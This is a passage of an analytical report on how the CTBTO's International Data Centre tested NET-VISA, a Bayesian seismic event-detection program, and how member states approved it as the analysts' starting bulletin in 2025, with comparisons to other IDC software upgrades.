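Five of the nine aftershocks would score below 0, so NET-VISA would reject them. This calculation is rough because the scores may come from different versions of the model. The 2013 test, for instance, scored only 300.3 in GA's version and 386.1 in the analysts'. But the calculation shows that location can determine whether NET-VISA accepts a weak event, which the 2013 test could not show.

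North Korea is also a poor example of a place without earthquakes. A place with no recorded events gets only the 0.1 percent share, which is a thousandth of the probability it would have if all places were equally likely, or 6.9 lower on a natural logarithmic scale. The test site's location term was 11.1 above the lowest one in the simulation. If the simulation still used the 0.1 percent share, the model gave the site at least 60 times the probability of an average place, so the location prior favoured the test. One possible reason is that the International Seismological Centre's catalogue lists explosions as well as earthquakes, so North Korea's earlier tests may have raised the probability there.

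By the same arithmetic, NET-VISA can penalise an explosion by at most 6.9 points compared with a program that has no preference for any place. GA's version of the 2006 test used 13 detections to determine the event, at about 7 points each, so an explosion in a quiet area needs roughly one extra good detection to offset the penalty. The penalty could easily cause NET-VISA to reject an event recorded by only three stations, though it makes no difference to one recorded by 20.

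Arora, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Uniform Prior and Event Definition Criteria*, tested the objection more directly by making all locations equally likely. NET-VISA then produced many more events and overlapped more with both the LEB and the REB, so the normal location prior does make the program miss some real events. But removing it also produced a very large number of false events. Adding the IDC's event definition criteria to control these gave results similar to the normal version's but somewhat worse.

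Nearly all the events in that comparison were earthquakes, so the location prior was bound to look good. Because the treaty is about explosions, a slightly worse average might be worth accepting in order to treat every place alike. The IDC could also run the two versions side by side and show analysts the extra events, as it did with NET-VISA and GA.

### What became of the planned stress tests?

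North Korea's announced tests cannot show how either program would handle a small explosion in an unexpected place, so in 2019 Le Bras and colleagues planned to test NET-VISA on artificial examples.

Kushida and Le Bras had already built the necessary tool. It uses NET-VISA's priors to predict, from an event's time, place, depth and magnitude, which stations should detect the event and what they should measure. They used it to simulate a magnitude 5.0 earthquake in the South Pacific and inserted 32 artificial detections into real IDC data. NET-VISA found the event, placed it about 5 kilometres from the correct location and one second early, and estimated its magnitude at 4.96. It also attached one real detection to the event. The test showed that the method worked, but only for an event that is easy to find, since it had a magnitude of 5.0 and 32 detections.

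*Comparing the performance of a Bayesian automatic waveform event associator (NET-VISA)* (Kushida and Le Bras, 2021) describes a later, harder test. The test inserted simulated explosions into data from two days, one with normal seismic activity and one with a great deal, to map the smallest magnitude that NET-VISA and GA could each detect in different parts of the world. This covers most of the 2019 plan, although an explosion on a busy day is not quite the same test as one right beside an aftershock sequence. The abstract describes the design but gives no magnitudes.

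The objection depends on those magnitudes. If NET-VISA can detect smaller explosions than GA even in quiet areas, its location prior is no reason to keep GA. If it can detect only larger ones there, states would have to weigh that loss against the many additional events it finds elsewhere. The simulation may also overstate NET-VISA's performance, because detections generated from its own model will fit that model better than real ones would. Without the results, the objection is well answered for explosions as large as those North Korea has announced, but still open for small ones.

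### Does it matter that the program retrained every week?

While the IDC ran NET-VISA alongside GA, the program recalculated its estimates of measurement error every week from the latest 60 days of the LEB. The same detections could therefore produce slightly different lists of events in March and June.

In an invented example, an arrival comes three seconds later than predicted at a station where timing errors typically have a spread of one second. The Laplace formula gives this arrival a probability density of 0.025. If larger errors over the latest 60 days raise the spread to 1.5 seconds, the density becomes 0.045, and the event's score, as a plain ratio, rises by a factor of 1.8. An event that scored 0.7 before the update would score about 1.3 after it and cross the threshold of 1, although nothing about the event or its signals has changed. Events supported by well-timed arrivals would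 score slightly lower after the same update.

According to Shashkin and colleagues, the experts feared that an error during the weekly training could interrupt operations, and they suggested training on ten or more years of data. Around 2020, IDC staff had asked whether weekly training was essential or whether priors that changed with the seasons would work as well.

It is reasonable to infer that states also objected because they could not reproduce the results. The CTBTO's secretariat supplies National Data Centres with NDC-in-a-Box, a software package that includes NET-VISA. According to *NDC-in-a-Box (NIAB) results of work in Australian NDC* (2025), the package is meant to let them independently reproduce the IDC's catalogue of seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound events. *NDC testing of the NET-VISA application integrated with SeisComP3* (2021) reports that Australia's centre tried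 this with VSEL3 and judged the match satisfactory.

A satisfactory match overall may not be enough in a dispute about a single event. If a state reran the software and did not get a suspicious event that was on the IDC's list, it would need to know whether the data, the program or the priors had differed. With weekly training, it would need the exact set of priors from the week in question, one of about 52 a year. The IDC could archive and distribute them all, so the result could still be reproduced, but this adds a step that could go wrong during a dispute.

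Long-term priors would make this much simpler. Under the plan Shashkin and colleagues describe, a single set would serve for a year or longer. The new training software also saves its input data in files, so others can repeat the training. Comparisons over time would be cleaner too, because if the number of events in a region suddenly rose, analysts could rule out last week's training as the cause. Results may still vary because NET-VISA tries random changes to each event as it searches, so two runs can match exactly only if they use the same random numbers.

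A ten-year average responds slowly to change. If a station gets new instruments, most of its training data still describe the old ones. There was reason for concern, because the earlier program that predicted which SEL3 events analysts would reject had performed much worse when trained on data from a different period. NET-VISA showed no such loss in the eight-week comparison of the two kinds of priors, where overlap with the LEB rose slightly. The IDC had once found 60 days to be the best training period, but its software could handle only about three months of data, so it had probably never tried much longer periods.

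Eight weeks is too short to show how well priors would work if they were kept for a year. Testing reproducibility directly would require processing the same day several times with priors from different weeks and counting the events that appear in some lists but not others. Still, the eight-week comparison suggests an answer to the IDC staff's question. Weekly learning does not appear to be essential, and dropping it would remove a possible source of failures with little or no loss of accuracy.

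### Why did NET-VISA list so many events in the eastern Mediterranean?

Bondár, Arora and Le Bras pointed out in 2019 that NET-VISA formed many more events than GA in the eastern Mediterranean. Over 15 months, NET-VISA's bulletin, VSEL3, listed 3,188 events there, 2.16 times as many as GA's bulletin, SEL3. At the worldwide ratio of 1.16, VSEL3 would have listed about 1,700, so nearly 1,500 events need another explanation.

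IDC staff suggested two explanations for the missing events. One was that GA might wrongly place some events in the deep earthquake zone under the Aegean. That could distort the depths in SEL3, but it cannot account for the missing events by itself, because an event at the wrong depth is still listed. The later bulletins do not support this explanation either, since it was NET-VISA that listed suspiciously many events worldwide at depths of 100 to 300 kilometres.

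The other explanation, which the IDC considered more likely, is that NET-VISA can start events from auxiliary stations. This fits well with the figures for the station on Crete, which contributed an average of 1.6 detections to each VSEL3 event in the region but only 0.2 to each SEL3 event. The 2023 experiment by Arora and colleagues also supports this explanation, because NET-VISA's list became shorter than SEL3 when the event definition criteria were added. The extra events NET-VISA finds compared with GA therefore seem to be largely ones that fail those criteria, as many events that rely on auxiliary stations would.

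The location prior may also have contributed, though this is an inference, not one of the IDC's suggestions. *Using ISC Data to Build a Prior of Seismicity for NET-VISA*, a 2015 conference talk, describes work on this prior, a map of likely event locations that draws on the International Seismological Centre's catalogue. Greece and Turkey have dense national networks that record many small earthquakes, so a catalogue built from such networks makes the region look more active, relative to the open ocean, than it is. NET-VISA would then accept weaker evidence for events there. Rerunning the same 15 months with a uniform location prior would show how much of the surplus depends on the prior.

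Analysts confirmed at least some of the additional events, so the surplus is not simply an error. But despite a worldwide average of 1.16, NET-VISA could still form fewer events than GA in some regions, and those regions would matter more to a monitoring body. IDC staff saw no strong regional bias in the map of events that analysts had added from VSEL3, but the map contained only NET-VISA's successes, so it could not have shown where NET-VISA did worse than GA. The staff called for a systematic study of regional differences. Until someone does one, the wider question of regional differences remains open, although auxiliary stations are a plausible explanation for one region.

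The 2023 experiment also supports Nikolova and Spiliopoulos's view that looser rules explain only part of NET-VISA's lead over GA. With the event definition criteria added, NET-VISA's list still overlapped more with the LEB and REB than SEL3 did, though it contained fewer events.

### Was the IDC too cautious?

The IDC had good reasons to be careful besides GA's record of detecting every nuclear test North Korea announced. Le Bras and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the IDC's products go to member states and to seismologists everywhere, so the introduction of new technology "must be carried out carefully". Miljanovic Tamarit and colleagues added that the automatic lists are the first IDC products that would point to a suspicious explosion. States receive these lists, including any mistakes, before an analyst has reviewed them.

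GA had found six out of six nuclear tests, but they were all at one site, and the weakest had a magnitude of 4.1. Even a program that missed a third of such tests would have about a 9 percent chance of finding all six, treating them as independent. The record is almost no evidence of whether GA would detect a small explosion in an unusual place, which is what people wanted NET-VISA to prove it could do. NET-VISA had found the 2009 and 2013 tests in off-line runs, and all six scored far above its threshold when Kushida and Le Bras applied its model to GA's versions of them. The evidence on nuclear tests was therefore similar for the two programs, but GA had the advantage of already being in place.

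The IDC waited until 2018 to use NET-VISA as a supplement to GA, even though analysts would still have received all of GA's events, so caution about replacing GA does not explain the delay. Development work explains part of it. Le Bras and colleagues date the addition of hydroacoustic processing to 2014–2015, infrasound to 2015–2017 and the analysts' interface to 2016–2017. But when all analysts began using NET-VISA in January 2018, it ran only on primary seismic stations, so the acoustic extensions were not needed for that step. With an earlier interface, the IDC could probably have introduced NET-VISA as a supplement several years sooner.

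Ali and colleagues found that the LEB had about 4.6 percent more events after analysts began using NET-VISA, or roughly six a day. By a rough estimate, the LEB might have gained nearly 9,000 events if the IDC had started using it in January 2014, four years earlier. In the first trial of the NET-VISA button, one in seven of the events that analysts added to a finished bulletin was good enough for the REB. At that rate, the REB would have gained about 1,250 events. Both figures could easily be too high, because the 2014 version was less developed and NET-VISA may not have caused the whole increase. Almost all of these events would have been earthquakes. North Korea carried out three nuclear tests in those four years, and GA detected all of them.

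After 2018, analysts saw the additional events that NET-VISA found, so keeping GA as the main program mostly meant extra work. The IDC may also have missed some small events because it still requested auxiliary recordings based on GA's early lists. But it kept every event that only GA could find while the questions about weak explosions and regional differences were unresolved, which made the decision reasonable. The wait before 2018 was much harder to justify, because using NET-VISA as a supplement would have put none of GA's events at risk.

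## How did member states review and approve the change?

IDC staff seem to have added NET-VISA to the analysts' tools on their own authority. When they describe how all analysts began using it in January 2018, they report a series of tests but mention no decision by member states. The proposal to replace the list that analysts start from, however, went to Working Group B (WGB), which accepted it at its 65th session, between 26 August and 5 September 2025.

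### Who decides what

The secretariat does the technical work and makes the case for a change. The heads of its technical divisions, including the IDC, brief WGB, which then considers what to do, according to Mayhew and Höfter. For software like NET-VISA, the waveform expert group examines the evidence in more detail and sends WGB a proposal. WGB then makes recommendations to the plenary.

Because these bodies aim for consensus, their decisions have no vote counts, and people outside the meetings cannot tell whether a decision was easy or close.

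It is unclear whether a software change also needs the plenary's approval. In its annual report for 2025, CTBTO credits only WGB with approving NET-VISA. By contrast, when Sri Lanka withdrew as host of a large inspection exercise that year, CTBTO records that the Commission itself agreed to negotiate with Namibia instead. The plenary met in November, two months after WGB's session, and may have adopted the NET-VISA proposal along with WGB's other recommendations. Or the secretariat may treat WGB's acceptance as enough for a change in provisional operations.

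The experts who attend WGB mostly work outside Vienna, many at national institutes that help run the monitoring system. NORSAR, for example, operates Norway's six stations and sent several people to the 65th session (NORSAR, 2025). It also gave the IDC software that year, and the United States' national data centre supplied a new interface for analysts. So some of the reviewers are insiders who write parts of the IDC's software or produce the data it uses, and they know the system well enough to ask hard questions.

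Delegates also have little time together. WGB's 34th session, in early 2010, lasted three weeks, while the 65th had nine working days. In those nine days, they also received the evaluation of an IDC experiment and a two-year programme for on-site inspections, and discussed how to maintain the station network. WGB meets twice a year, so a proposal that is not ready, or that one delegation wants more time to consider, is delayed by six months.

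### How experts work between sessions

The experts can therefore also exchange views on the Experts Communication System, an online platform closed to the public, and at technical meetings that the secretariat calls on particular subjects.

One such group worked on the IDC's project to rebuild its waveform software as modern open-source code. CTBTO's *IDC SHI Reengineering Alpha Tester Group (ATG) Technical Meeting (Resumed)* (2025) reports that the group met online for three hours on each of two afternoons in June 2025 to involve national data centres in the project. By the time it finished in July, 25 centres had tried the new analysts' interface and sent useful comments. These centres represent about one in eight of WGB's 187 member states. Although the group was not reviewing NET-VISA, this gives an idea of how many states take part in detailed work on software.

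Many of the other states would find it hard to take part. The group worked only in English, although the Commission has six languages. Since 2022, 17 states have set up or revived a data centre with the secretariat's help, including Somalia and Latvia in 2025. So when WGB reaches consensus on an algorithm, most of its members are probably relying on the secretariat and a few well-equipped national centres.

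### How the commissioning plan frames a change of software

The IDC is still working through a seven-phase commissioning plan. The first four phases cover design and planning, and the last three are meant to make the IDC fully available by the time the treaty enters into force. In 2025 the Commission was still drafting the validation and acceptance plan for use in phase 6. Two technical meetings that year dealt with revision 6.0 of the document.

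NET-VISA needed WGB's agreement, but states had not yet formally accepted the system it was part of, so the program it replaced had not passed a final acceptance test. This probably made the change easier. Once states have validated the IDC with one network-processing program, replacing that program would presumably mean repeating some of the validation, which is a reason to make such changes beforehand.

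CTBTO's annual report covers commissioning and software improvements under separate headings and does not connect them. They also seem to have had different kinds of review. For the 2024 Experiment, which was part of the commissioning work, Australia, Bolivia, Egypt, Italy, Mauritania and Spain each nominated an expert to an external evaluation team, and WGB received the team's report. For NET-VISA, CTBTO mentions only presentations to the waveform expert group. An external evaluation would have been useful because most published comparisons with GA come from NET-VISA's developers and IDC staff.

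### How NET-VISA first reached states' experts

WGB heard about NET-VISA very early. Le Bras and colleagues list a talk by Stuart Russell, which they label "Technology Refreshment", at the 34th session. That session ran from 15 February to 5 March 2010, less than a year after the workshop that started the project. In their diagram of the process, a technology refreshment proposal comes between the proof of concept and the working prototype, so WGB's experts learned of the idea before the IDC had anything to install.

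WGB had little to decide at that stage. The experts learned from the talk that the IDC might one day want to replace GA, and the talk presented the change as the renewal of an ageing component. The talk took place between two smaller scientific meetings, one in November 2009 on combining data from different kinds of sensor and a workshop in Montpellier in September 2010 on machine learning and the Earth's structure.

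The IDC involved states' experts again after the off-line tests, giving them results to evaluate before it tried the program on its testbed. Two scientists from AWE Blacknest, the British centre for seismic monitoring of nuclear tests, also co-authored the 2019 talk by Le Bras and colleagues. At least one national centre was therefore in close contact with the developers, but the slides give no details of what the two scientists contributed or of any British position on the software.

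Australia's part is easier to follow because its experts published both their criticism of NET-VISA and their attempt to reproduce the IDC's list with their own copy of the program.

### NDC in a box

The Australian experts could do this because the secretariat supplies NET-VISA to states as part of the NDC in a Box package. *The NDC in a Box waveform data processing tools* (Poplavskiy and Perez, 2025) notes that many national data centres process continuous waveform data in real time. The package also includes SeisComP, a widely used system for monitoring earthquakes; a program for infrasound; and Geotool, which users need to review events by hand. With these tools, a centre can produce its own list of events from raw recordings without using the IDC's list.

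Running the program is more useful than a presentation to a state that has to approve a change, because the state can choose a day or region that matters to it and look at the events. But the state needs the right version. In June 2019 the IDC was still planning to upgrade its NET-VISA to version 2.3.11 to make it compatible with the one in the package. Until then, differences between the IDC's list and a state's own could have come from the difference in software versions.

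The same problem may have returned in 2025. The secretariat released version 7.2 of the package in February, half a year before WGB accepted NET-VISA with long-term priors. CTBTO lists improvements to SeisComP, the infrasound program and Geotool for that version. A state that wanted to reproduce the new starting bulletin would probably have needed a later copy of NET-VISA, or at least the new priors.

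### What Working Group B accepted in 2025

At the 65th session, the waveform expert group reviewed six presentations about a plan to "swap the current event formation algorithm" in provisional operations for the latest version of NET-VISA. The aim was to give analysts a better starting point for the Reviewed Event Bulletin. The group then proposed that analysts start from the bulletin that the latest version produces with long-term priors, and that authorised users be able to obtain this bulletin through the Verification Data Messaging System, one of the CTBTO's channels for sending data and products to states. WGB accepted the proposal.

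The long-term priors are the clearest case of states' experts changing the program. Shashkin and colleagues say their "main motivation" for developing these priors was the experts' worry about weekly retraining. The priors hardly changed accuracy, so their main benefit was probably that the experts no longer had this reason to object.

The work seems to have finished shortly before WGB's session. In the abstract of their conference poster, Shashkin and colleagues gave the training period as five to ten years and wrote of what the approach "could" deliver. The poster, which they showed on 11 September 2025, six days after the session ended, gives a training period of about ten years and reports measured results for 13 May to 8 July. If those dates are in 2025, the test ended seven weeks before the session began.

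### What the decision left open

The plan that the experts reviewed sounds broader than the proposal that WGB accepted. Swapping the algorithm could mean using NET-VISA for all three automatic runs, including those that produce SEL1 and SEL2. The accepted proposal covers only the bulletin that analysts start from, so the IDC could carry it out by using NET-VISA for the last run and keeping GA for the first two.

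The narrower reading seems more likely, at least for the first step, though there is some evidence for each. WGB agreed separately on who could receive the new bulletin. Under the treaty, as CTBTO (2025) summarises it, the IDC must make its products available to states, and they already receive SEL3. If NET-VISA's bulletin were simply to become SEL3, there would have been little need for a separate agreement on access. In favour of the broader reading, the IDC had been testing NET-VISA in all three runs since its 2013 simulation, and in 2019 Le Bras and colleagues put full replacement of GA first among their next steps.

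The difference would matter most just after a suspected nuclear test. Mayhew and Höfter note that the Commission can call an emergency meeting at short notice, and that the secretariat supplies data and analysis for it. SEL1 and SEL2 would be the only automatic lists available in the first hours. If GA still produces them, NET-VISA's better record with small events will not help the people who look at those lists first.

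Other practical questions remain open in CTBTO's account:

- It is not clear whether analysts will still see the events that only GA finds. IDC analysts had recommended in 2023 that the two programs exchange roles, which would keep GA as a supplement. Dropping GA altogether would save effort but remove a safeguard.
- CTBTO does not mention whether the accepted version applies the event definition criteria, the subject of Nikolova and Spiliopoulos's objection.
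- "The latest version" could mean the one that the experts reviewed or whichever is newest at the time. If it means the newest, the IDC could install later versions without asking WGB again. States would then have approved a program that can change considerably after their review.

The decision also applies only to provisional operations, so it does not settle which program the IDC will use when it reaches phase 6 of the commissioning plan or after the treaty enters into force.

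WGB's acceptance does not prove that analysts have started working from the new list. CTBTO's annual report for 2025, published in June 2026, gives no date for the switch. The IDC may also have had to schedule the work around its software rebuilding project, which it expected to reach major milestones in 2026.

### Where the sixteen years went

The table brings together the main steps from the workshop to WGB's decision.

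| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2009 | CTBTO experts and machine-learning researchers meet at a workshop |
| June 2009 | The researchers present a talk and a poster at the CTBTO's scientific conference |
| February–March 2010 | Russell speaks to WGB at its 34th session |
| 2011 | The IDC evaluates a prototype |
| June–September 2012 | The IDC runs NET-VISA and GA on the same data for three months |
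| 2014–2017 | Developers add hydroacoustic and infrasound processing and an interface for analysts |
| 2015–2017 | The IDC simulates the whole of 2013 |
| July 2017 | NET-VISA starts running daily, and two analysts try out its events |
| January 2018 | All analysts begin using it as a supplement |
| June 2018 | Its daily list covers all three waveform technologies |
| June 2019 | IDC staff list full replacement of GA as a next step |
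| 2021 | The IDC presents a test of all three runs on data from 2016 |
| 2023 | IDC analysts recommend that NET-VISA and GA exchange roles |
| August–September 2025 | WGB accepts NET-VISA's bulletin as the analysts' starting point |

Measured between these dates, the process took 16 years and 6 months.

| Stage | Length | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| From the workshop to WGB's first presentation | 11 months | 6% |
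| From that presentation to the three-month run | 2 years 4 months | 14% |
| Off-line tests and further development | 5 years 1 month | 31% |
| Daily running with two analysts | 6 months | 3% |
| From use by all analysts to WGB's acceptance | 7 years 8 months | 46% |

The research went quickly, and the IDC was running NET-VISA beside GA a little over three years after the workshop. More than three-quarters of the total time came after that, and the longest stage began when every analyst was already using the program. If WGB met twice a year, as its session numbering implies, it met 15 times between January 2018 and the session at which it accepted the proposal.

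This last stage took so long partly because the software was unfinished. WGB could not approve long-term priors before someone had built them, and the IDC still had to test NET-VISA without GA's early lists. But IDC staff were already asking by early 2020 whether weekly training was necessary, and rewriting the training software to handle ten years of data was a sizeable job but hardly five years' work. Either the IDC gave it low priority, perhaps because the larger rebuilding project had entered its implementation phase in 2019, or delegations had other doubts that took time to settle, or both.

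Published sources cannot settle this, because many WGB papers are restricted. Neither the six presentations from 2025 nor any record of what WGB said after Russell's 2010 talk has been published. It is also unknown whether the secretariat proposed the change at an earlier session and had to withdraw it. Shashkin and colleagues mention only "experts" and name no person or country. Australia's published criticism is not evidence that it delayed the decision, since states with stronger objections may have raised them only in the meetings.

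## Have other new algorithms followed the same route?

NET-VISA is one of several programs that the IDC has recently adopted or is still testing. A new display of the network's sensitivity went from prototype to daily use in about three years, while a new workstation for analysts will take at least nine. One possible reason is that the IDC takes longer to adopt software that changes a product states rely on. Another is that it adopts software faster if a member state supplied it.

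### The re-engineering project

Several of these changes belong to the project to rebuild the IDC's waveform software. Breitenfellner, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *The International Data Centre Re-engineering Project, Phase 2*, explain that the IDC had spent 16 years replacing major parts of the system without an up-to-date overall design, which left it with duplicated code and outdated technology. From January 2014 to April 2017, the IDC and Sandia National Laboratories in the United States developed a new design, which experts from member states reviewed once a year. The team turned 340 requirements into 1,238 detailed specifications, according to *The IDC RP2 Requirements Definition Process and the Role of Storyboards* (2017).

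The IDC planned to start writing the software in early 2019 and finish in about four years. It wanted new components to be "equivalent or superior in performance" to the old ones, which is easy to check when the new program should produce the same results as the old one. NET-VISA was meant to produce different results, so the IDC had to show that they were better, without a complete list of real events to compare them with.

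The project has taken much longer than planned. In *Progress on the modernization of the IDC seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound data*, Arnal, Zachar and colleagues expected work on the analysts' interface to continue until 2028. Even a new system for monitoring the stations' condition, which has no part in forming events, was still in a test environment in 2025.

### A new display for threshold monitoring

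Threshold monitoring estimates the size of the smallest event that the network could detect at a given place and time. *Interactive event detection assessment of the International Monitoring System* (Kværna, Johansen and colleagues, 2025) defines the threshold as the magnitude that at least three stations would detect with 90 percent confidence. The software updates it every 10 seconds because station failures, noise and lingering signals from large earthquakes keep changing it.

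In an invented example, the four best stations for monitoring a place can detect events there down to magnitudes 3.4, 3.6, 3.9 and 4.3. Leaving aside the confidence margin, the smallest event that three stations would detect has magnitude 3.9. If an earthquake elsewhere then shakes the best station so much that it can detect only events of magnitude 4.5 or above, this three-station threshold rises to 4.3. If that lasts ten minutes, the average threshold for the hour is only 3.97, so someone who sees just the average would miss the temporary rise.

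Threshold monitoring dates back to at least 1994, when NORSAR (1994) described a prototype that covered the globe with 2,562 points and needed 50 minutes of computing for each hour of data. The IDC has used the method since the centre was set up, but the IDC's maps showed only the average and the worst value for each hour. NORSAR's new interface shows the 10-second values, so a user can see when the network was less sensitive and for how long.

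According to Arnal and colleagues, NORSAR shared a prototype in December 2021 and formally donated the software in January 2025. The IDC put it into internal operation the same month. Validation was comparatively simple because the interface displays estimates that the IDC was already making. Anyone can average the 10-second values over an hour and compare the result with the old map. Users outside the IDC could not yet open the new version in 2025, but giving them access was among the next steps.

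### A new workstation for analysts

The Interactive Analysis Interface will replace the Analyst Review Station, which IDC analysts have used to edit events since the 1990s. Harris, Aur and McMahon describe the interface as part of the Geophysical Monitoring System, which Sandia is developing for the United States' national data centre. The United States gives the IDC open-source versions.

The interface does not decide which events to propose, so the IDC could test it by having analysts produce the same day's bulletin in both programs and comparing the results. The published accounts mention no such comparison, only comments from the 25 national centres that tried the interface until July 2025.

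It has still been one of the slowest changes. The first open-source release of the wider system, in December 2018, could do very little. By 2025 users could filter waveforms, edit detections, build events and undo mistakes, but the IDC still had to adapt the software to its own data and procedures. The IDC also depends on releases from a team working mainly for another customer.

### How PMCC finds a sound wave

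The IDC detects infrasound at its array stations using Progressive Multi-Channel Correlation (PMCC), a method that French seismologists devised in the 1990s. Each array has 4 to 15 sensors spread over 1 to 3 kilometres, according to *Advances in Operational Processing at the International Data Centre* (Mialle, Brown and Arora, 2019).

The method starts with three sensors, A, B and C. It compares their recordings in pairs, shifting one against the other until they match best, which gives a time delay for each pair. If a single wave crossed all three sensors, the delays around the triangle must add up to zero:

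t(A to B) + t(B to C) + t(C to A) = 0

For example, a sound might reach B 2.0 seconds after A, and C 0.9 seconds after B. The delay from C back to A is then −2.9 seconds, so the three delays add up to zero. In random noise, the shifts that give the best match for each pair are unrelated. The delays might be 2.0, 0.9 and −1.3 seconds, which add up to 1.6, so the program rejects them.

When the sum is close to zero, the program adds more distant sensors, as long as their delays fit the same wave. The wider spacing makes the estimates of the wave's direction and speed more precise. The program repeats this for many short time windows and frequency bands, then groups neighbouring results with similar directions and speeds into one detection.

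An expert can check a PMCC detection using one station's recordings, whereas checking a NET-VISA event requires data from several stations and a judgement about whether all the signals came from one source. However, a PMCC detection shows only that a wave crossed the array. The wave may have come from surf or a volcano, and network processing is still needed to determine which detections belong to an event.

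The IDC's first infrasound system took about as long as NET-VISA to reach daily use. *The International Data Centre infrasound processing system, a 25 years travel* (Mialle, Bittner and colleagues, 2021) dates the first data to 2001 and the operational system to 2010. NET-VISA took just under nine years to go from the 2009 workshop to use by all analysts. Infrasound had no established event list to protect, so caution about replacing GA may explain less of NET-VISA's early delay than it seems to.

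Analysts reviewed more than 40,000 infrasound events over the next ten years, and the IDC redesigned its signal detection around a newer program, DTK-GPMCC. Version 7.4.2 entered operations in 2025. CTBTO reports better performance and an easier interface but gives no figures. France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, probably supplied the program, since it demonstrated a related tool, DTK-DIVA. Vergoz, Le Pichon and colleagues used DTK-DIVA to map the infrasound network's sensitivity in *Tracking of fine scale infrasound IMS network performances in near real time*.

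Different infrasound detections can produce different events in SEL2 and SEL3, so this upgrade affected lists that states receive. CTBTO's annual report mentions no WGB decision about the upgrade. States may have discussed it, but the IDC seems to have treated it as routine maintenance.

### Locating events with a three-dimensional Earth

LocOO3D, also from Sandia, calculates an event's location after other software has grouped the detections. Like the IDC's current locator, LocSAT, it uses least squares.

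LocOO3D can also use SALSA3D, a model in which P-wave speed varies with location as well as depth. This matters most for weak events, which are often recorded at only a few stations within about 20 degrees. Variations in the crust and upper mantle can make those waves arrive noticeably earlier or later than a model based only on depth predicts. States' experts had raised this problem by 1998, when, according to NORSAR's *Recommendations for Seismic Event Location Calibration Development* (1999), an expert group in WGB asked for regional travel times, starting with North America, Eurasia and Australia. The IDC now applies corrections for particular regions and stations.

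The accuracy of a suspicious event's location affects what states can do about it, because the treaty limits an on-site inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, the area of a circle with a radius of about 18 kilometres. In the 2013 ground-truth check, the analysts' locations were off by an average of 21 kilometres.

McMahon, Harris and Aur (2025) explain in *Event Location in the Geophysical Monitoring System (GMS)* that LocOO3D can run with the IDC's existing Earth models. The IDC can therefore check whether LocOO3D reproduces LocSAT's locations before changing the model. Any differences must then come from the software or its settings. McMahon and colleagues found it hard to match the settings exactly, but described the early results as promising.

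The three-dimensional model needs a different test because it is supposed to change the estimated locations of events. The IDC can test it against ground-truth events. *Application of a Global 3D Model to Improve Regional Event Locations* set a precedent by using a different three-dimensional model to relocate about 200 earthquakes and nuclear explosions in Eurasia. NET-VISA had no equally clear test for false events.

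The IDC began designing its validation plan in May 2025, and CTBTO describes the work as a three-phase project. LocOO3D can't easily serve as a supplement the way NET-VISA did. The IDC could show analysts two locations for each event, but it wants automatic and interactive processing to give consistent results, so it would eventually have to change both types of processing.

### Matching a new event to an old one

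Waveform cross-correlation uses the recording of a known event, called a master event, as a template. The software slides the template along another recording and calculates at each position

r = Σ(x × m) / √(Σx² × Σm²)

where m is the template, x is the stretch of recording beside it, and the sums run over all the samples. If the two have exactly the same shape, r is 1, even if one is a thousand times weaker. Like SIG-VISA, the method relies on the similar waveforms of neighbouring events.

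Correio do Estado's *Testes nucleares da Coreia do Norte provocam terremotos* describes how sensitive the method can be. Researchers led by Xingli Fan and Kwang-Hee Kim used 90 known events near North Korea's test site as templates and found 1,399 earthquakes, down to about magnitude 1.3, that occurred there between 2008 and 2025. They used stations in northeastern China and South Korea, some only 80 to 200 kilometres away, so the IMS could not be expected to do as well.

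Cross-correlation's main weakness is that it is much worse at finding a first test somewhere new than a repeat. The catalogues contained no natural crustal earthquakes near the same site before the tests, so there was probably no suitable template for the first explosion, in 2006.

False matches are also a problem in a continuous search. At 40 samples a second, a year of data contains about 1.3 billion positions to compare with each template. If only one position in 100 million matched by chance, the search would still return about 13 false matches a year at one sensor. Requiring matches at several stations would remove most of them, but the IDC would have to set and test that rule.

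The IDC avoids much of this difficulty by developing cross-correlation for expert technical analysis, a service in which it studies a particular event at a state's request. The software compares an already detected event with earlier ones. An expert can overlay the waveforms and judge the match, and a poor match does not add a false event to any list. This makes validation easier, but the IDC was still preparing the software in 2025. One reason for the slow adoption may be that the treaty's protocol, which provides for the service, is not yet in force.

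### Neural networks for detecting signals

Neural-network detectors would replace an earlier step, the search for signals in station recordings. Researchers have considered this for decades. *Data to test and evaluate the performance of neural-network architectures* describes a data set of 241 events from two Norwegian arrays, while a more recent NORSAR project had arrivals from more than 30,000 events.

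In 2026 Andreas Köhler and colleagues published a study in the *Journal of Geophysical Research: Machine Learning and Computation*, using 30 years of data from arrays run by NORSAR and others. As Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reports, they tried three ways of handling an array:

- apply the network to each sensor separately and combine the results;
- combine the sensors' signals into beams first and train the network on those;
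- give the network all the recordings and let it learn how to combine them.

Training on beams gave the most accurate detections. Letting the network combine the recordings was less accurate but needed the least computing, and Köhler and colleagues recommend it for real-time monitoring.

The network worked less well outside the region that supplied its training data, mainly on S waves, which arrive after P waves. Its P-wave detection transferred well. That is encouraging for the IDC, which relies heavily on P waves, but many of the P waves it uses come from very distant events. *Evaluating PhaseNet on Teleseismic Data with MsPASS* (2026) reports that PhaseNet, a widely used neural network for marking arrivals, can perform much worse on distant earthquakes than on local ones. A version trained on regional signals did poorly on 1.6 million recordings in which analysts had marked the P-wave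 arrivals. A network that works in a new region could therefore still fail at a new distance, so the IDC would need to test both.

Other results are promising but limited. The models in *Deep learning models for regional phase detection on seismic stations* (Myklebust and Köhler, 2024) outperformed the existing detector at the ARCES array in northern Norway, but the continuous test lasted only four days. *Deep learning for seismic array processing pipelines* (Kohler, Dando and colleagues, 2025) reports clear improvements for regional events in northern Europe, where NORSAR has plenty of training data.

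Installing such a detector at the IDC would also affect NET-VISA, whose detection probabilities and false-detection rates describe the current detector. The IDC would have to either run the new detector over about ten years of archived recordings to keep long-term priors or accept a shorter training period. The LEB would be a biased reference, because analysts built it largely from signals that the current detector had found.

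The CTBTO is interested in the approach. For a meeting in May 2026, *HPC Workshop for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Chi, 2025) invited papers on machine learning for signal detection, array processing and operational use. The published tests of these detectors are still off-line research outside the IDC.

### What explains the differences in speed?

| Software | Supplier | Time | Stage reached |
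|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold display | Norway (NORSAR) | 3 years from prototype | Internal operation |
| Analysts' interface | United States (Sandia) | At least 9 years, to 2028 | Tests by national centres |
| Infrasound system | IDC; DTK-GPMCC probably from France | 9 years for the first system | Feeds the standard automatic lists |
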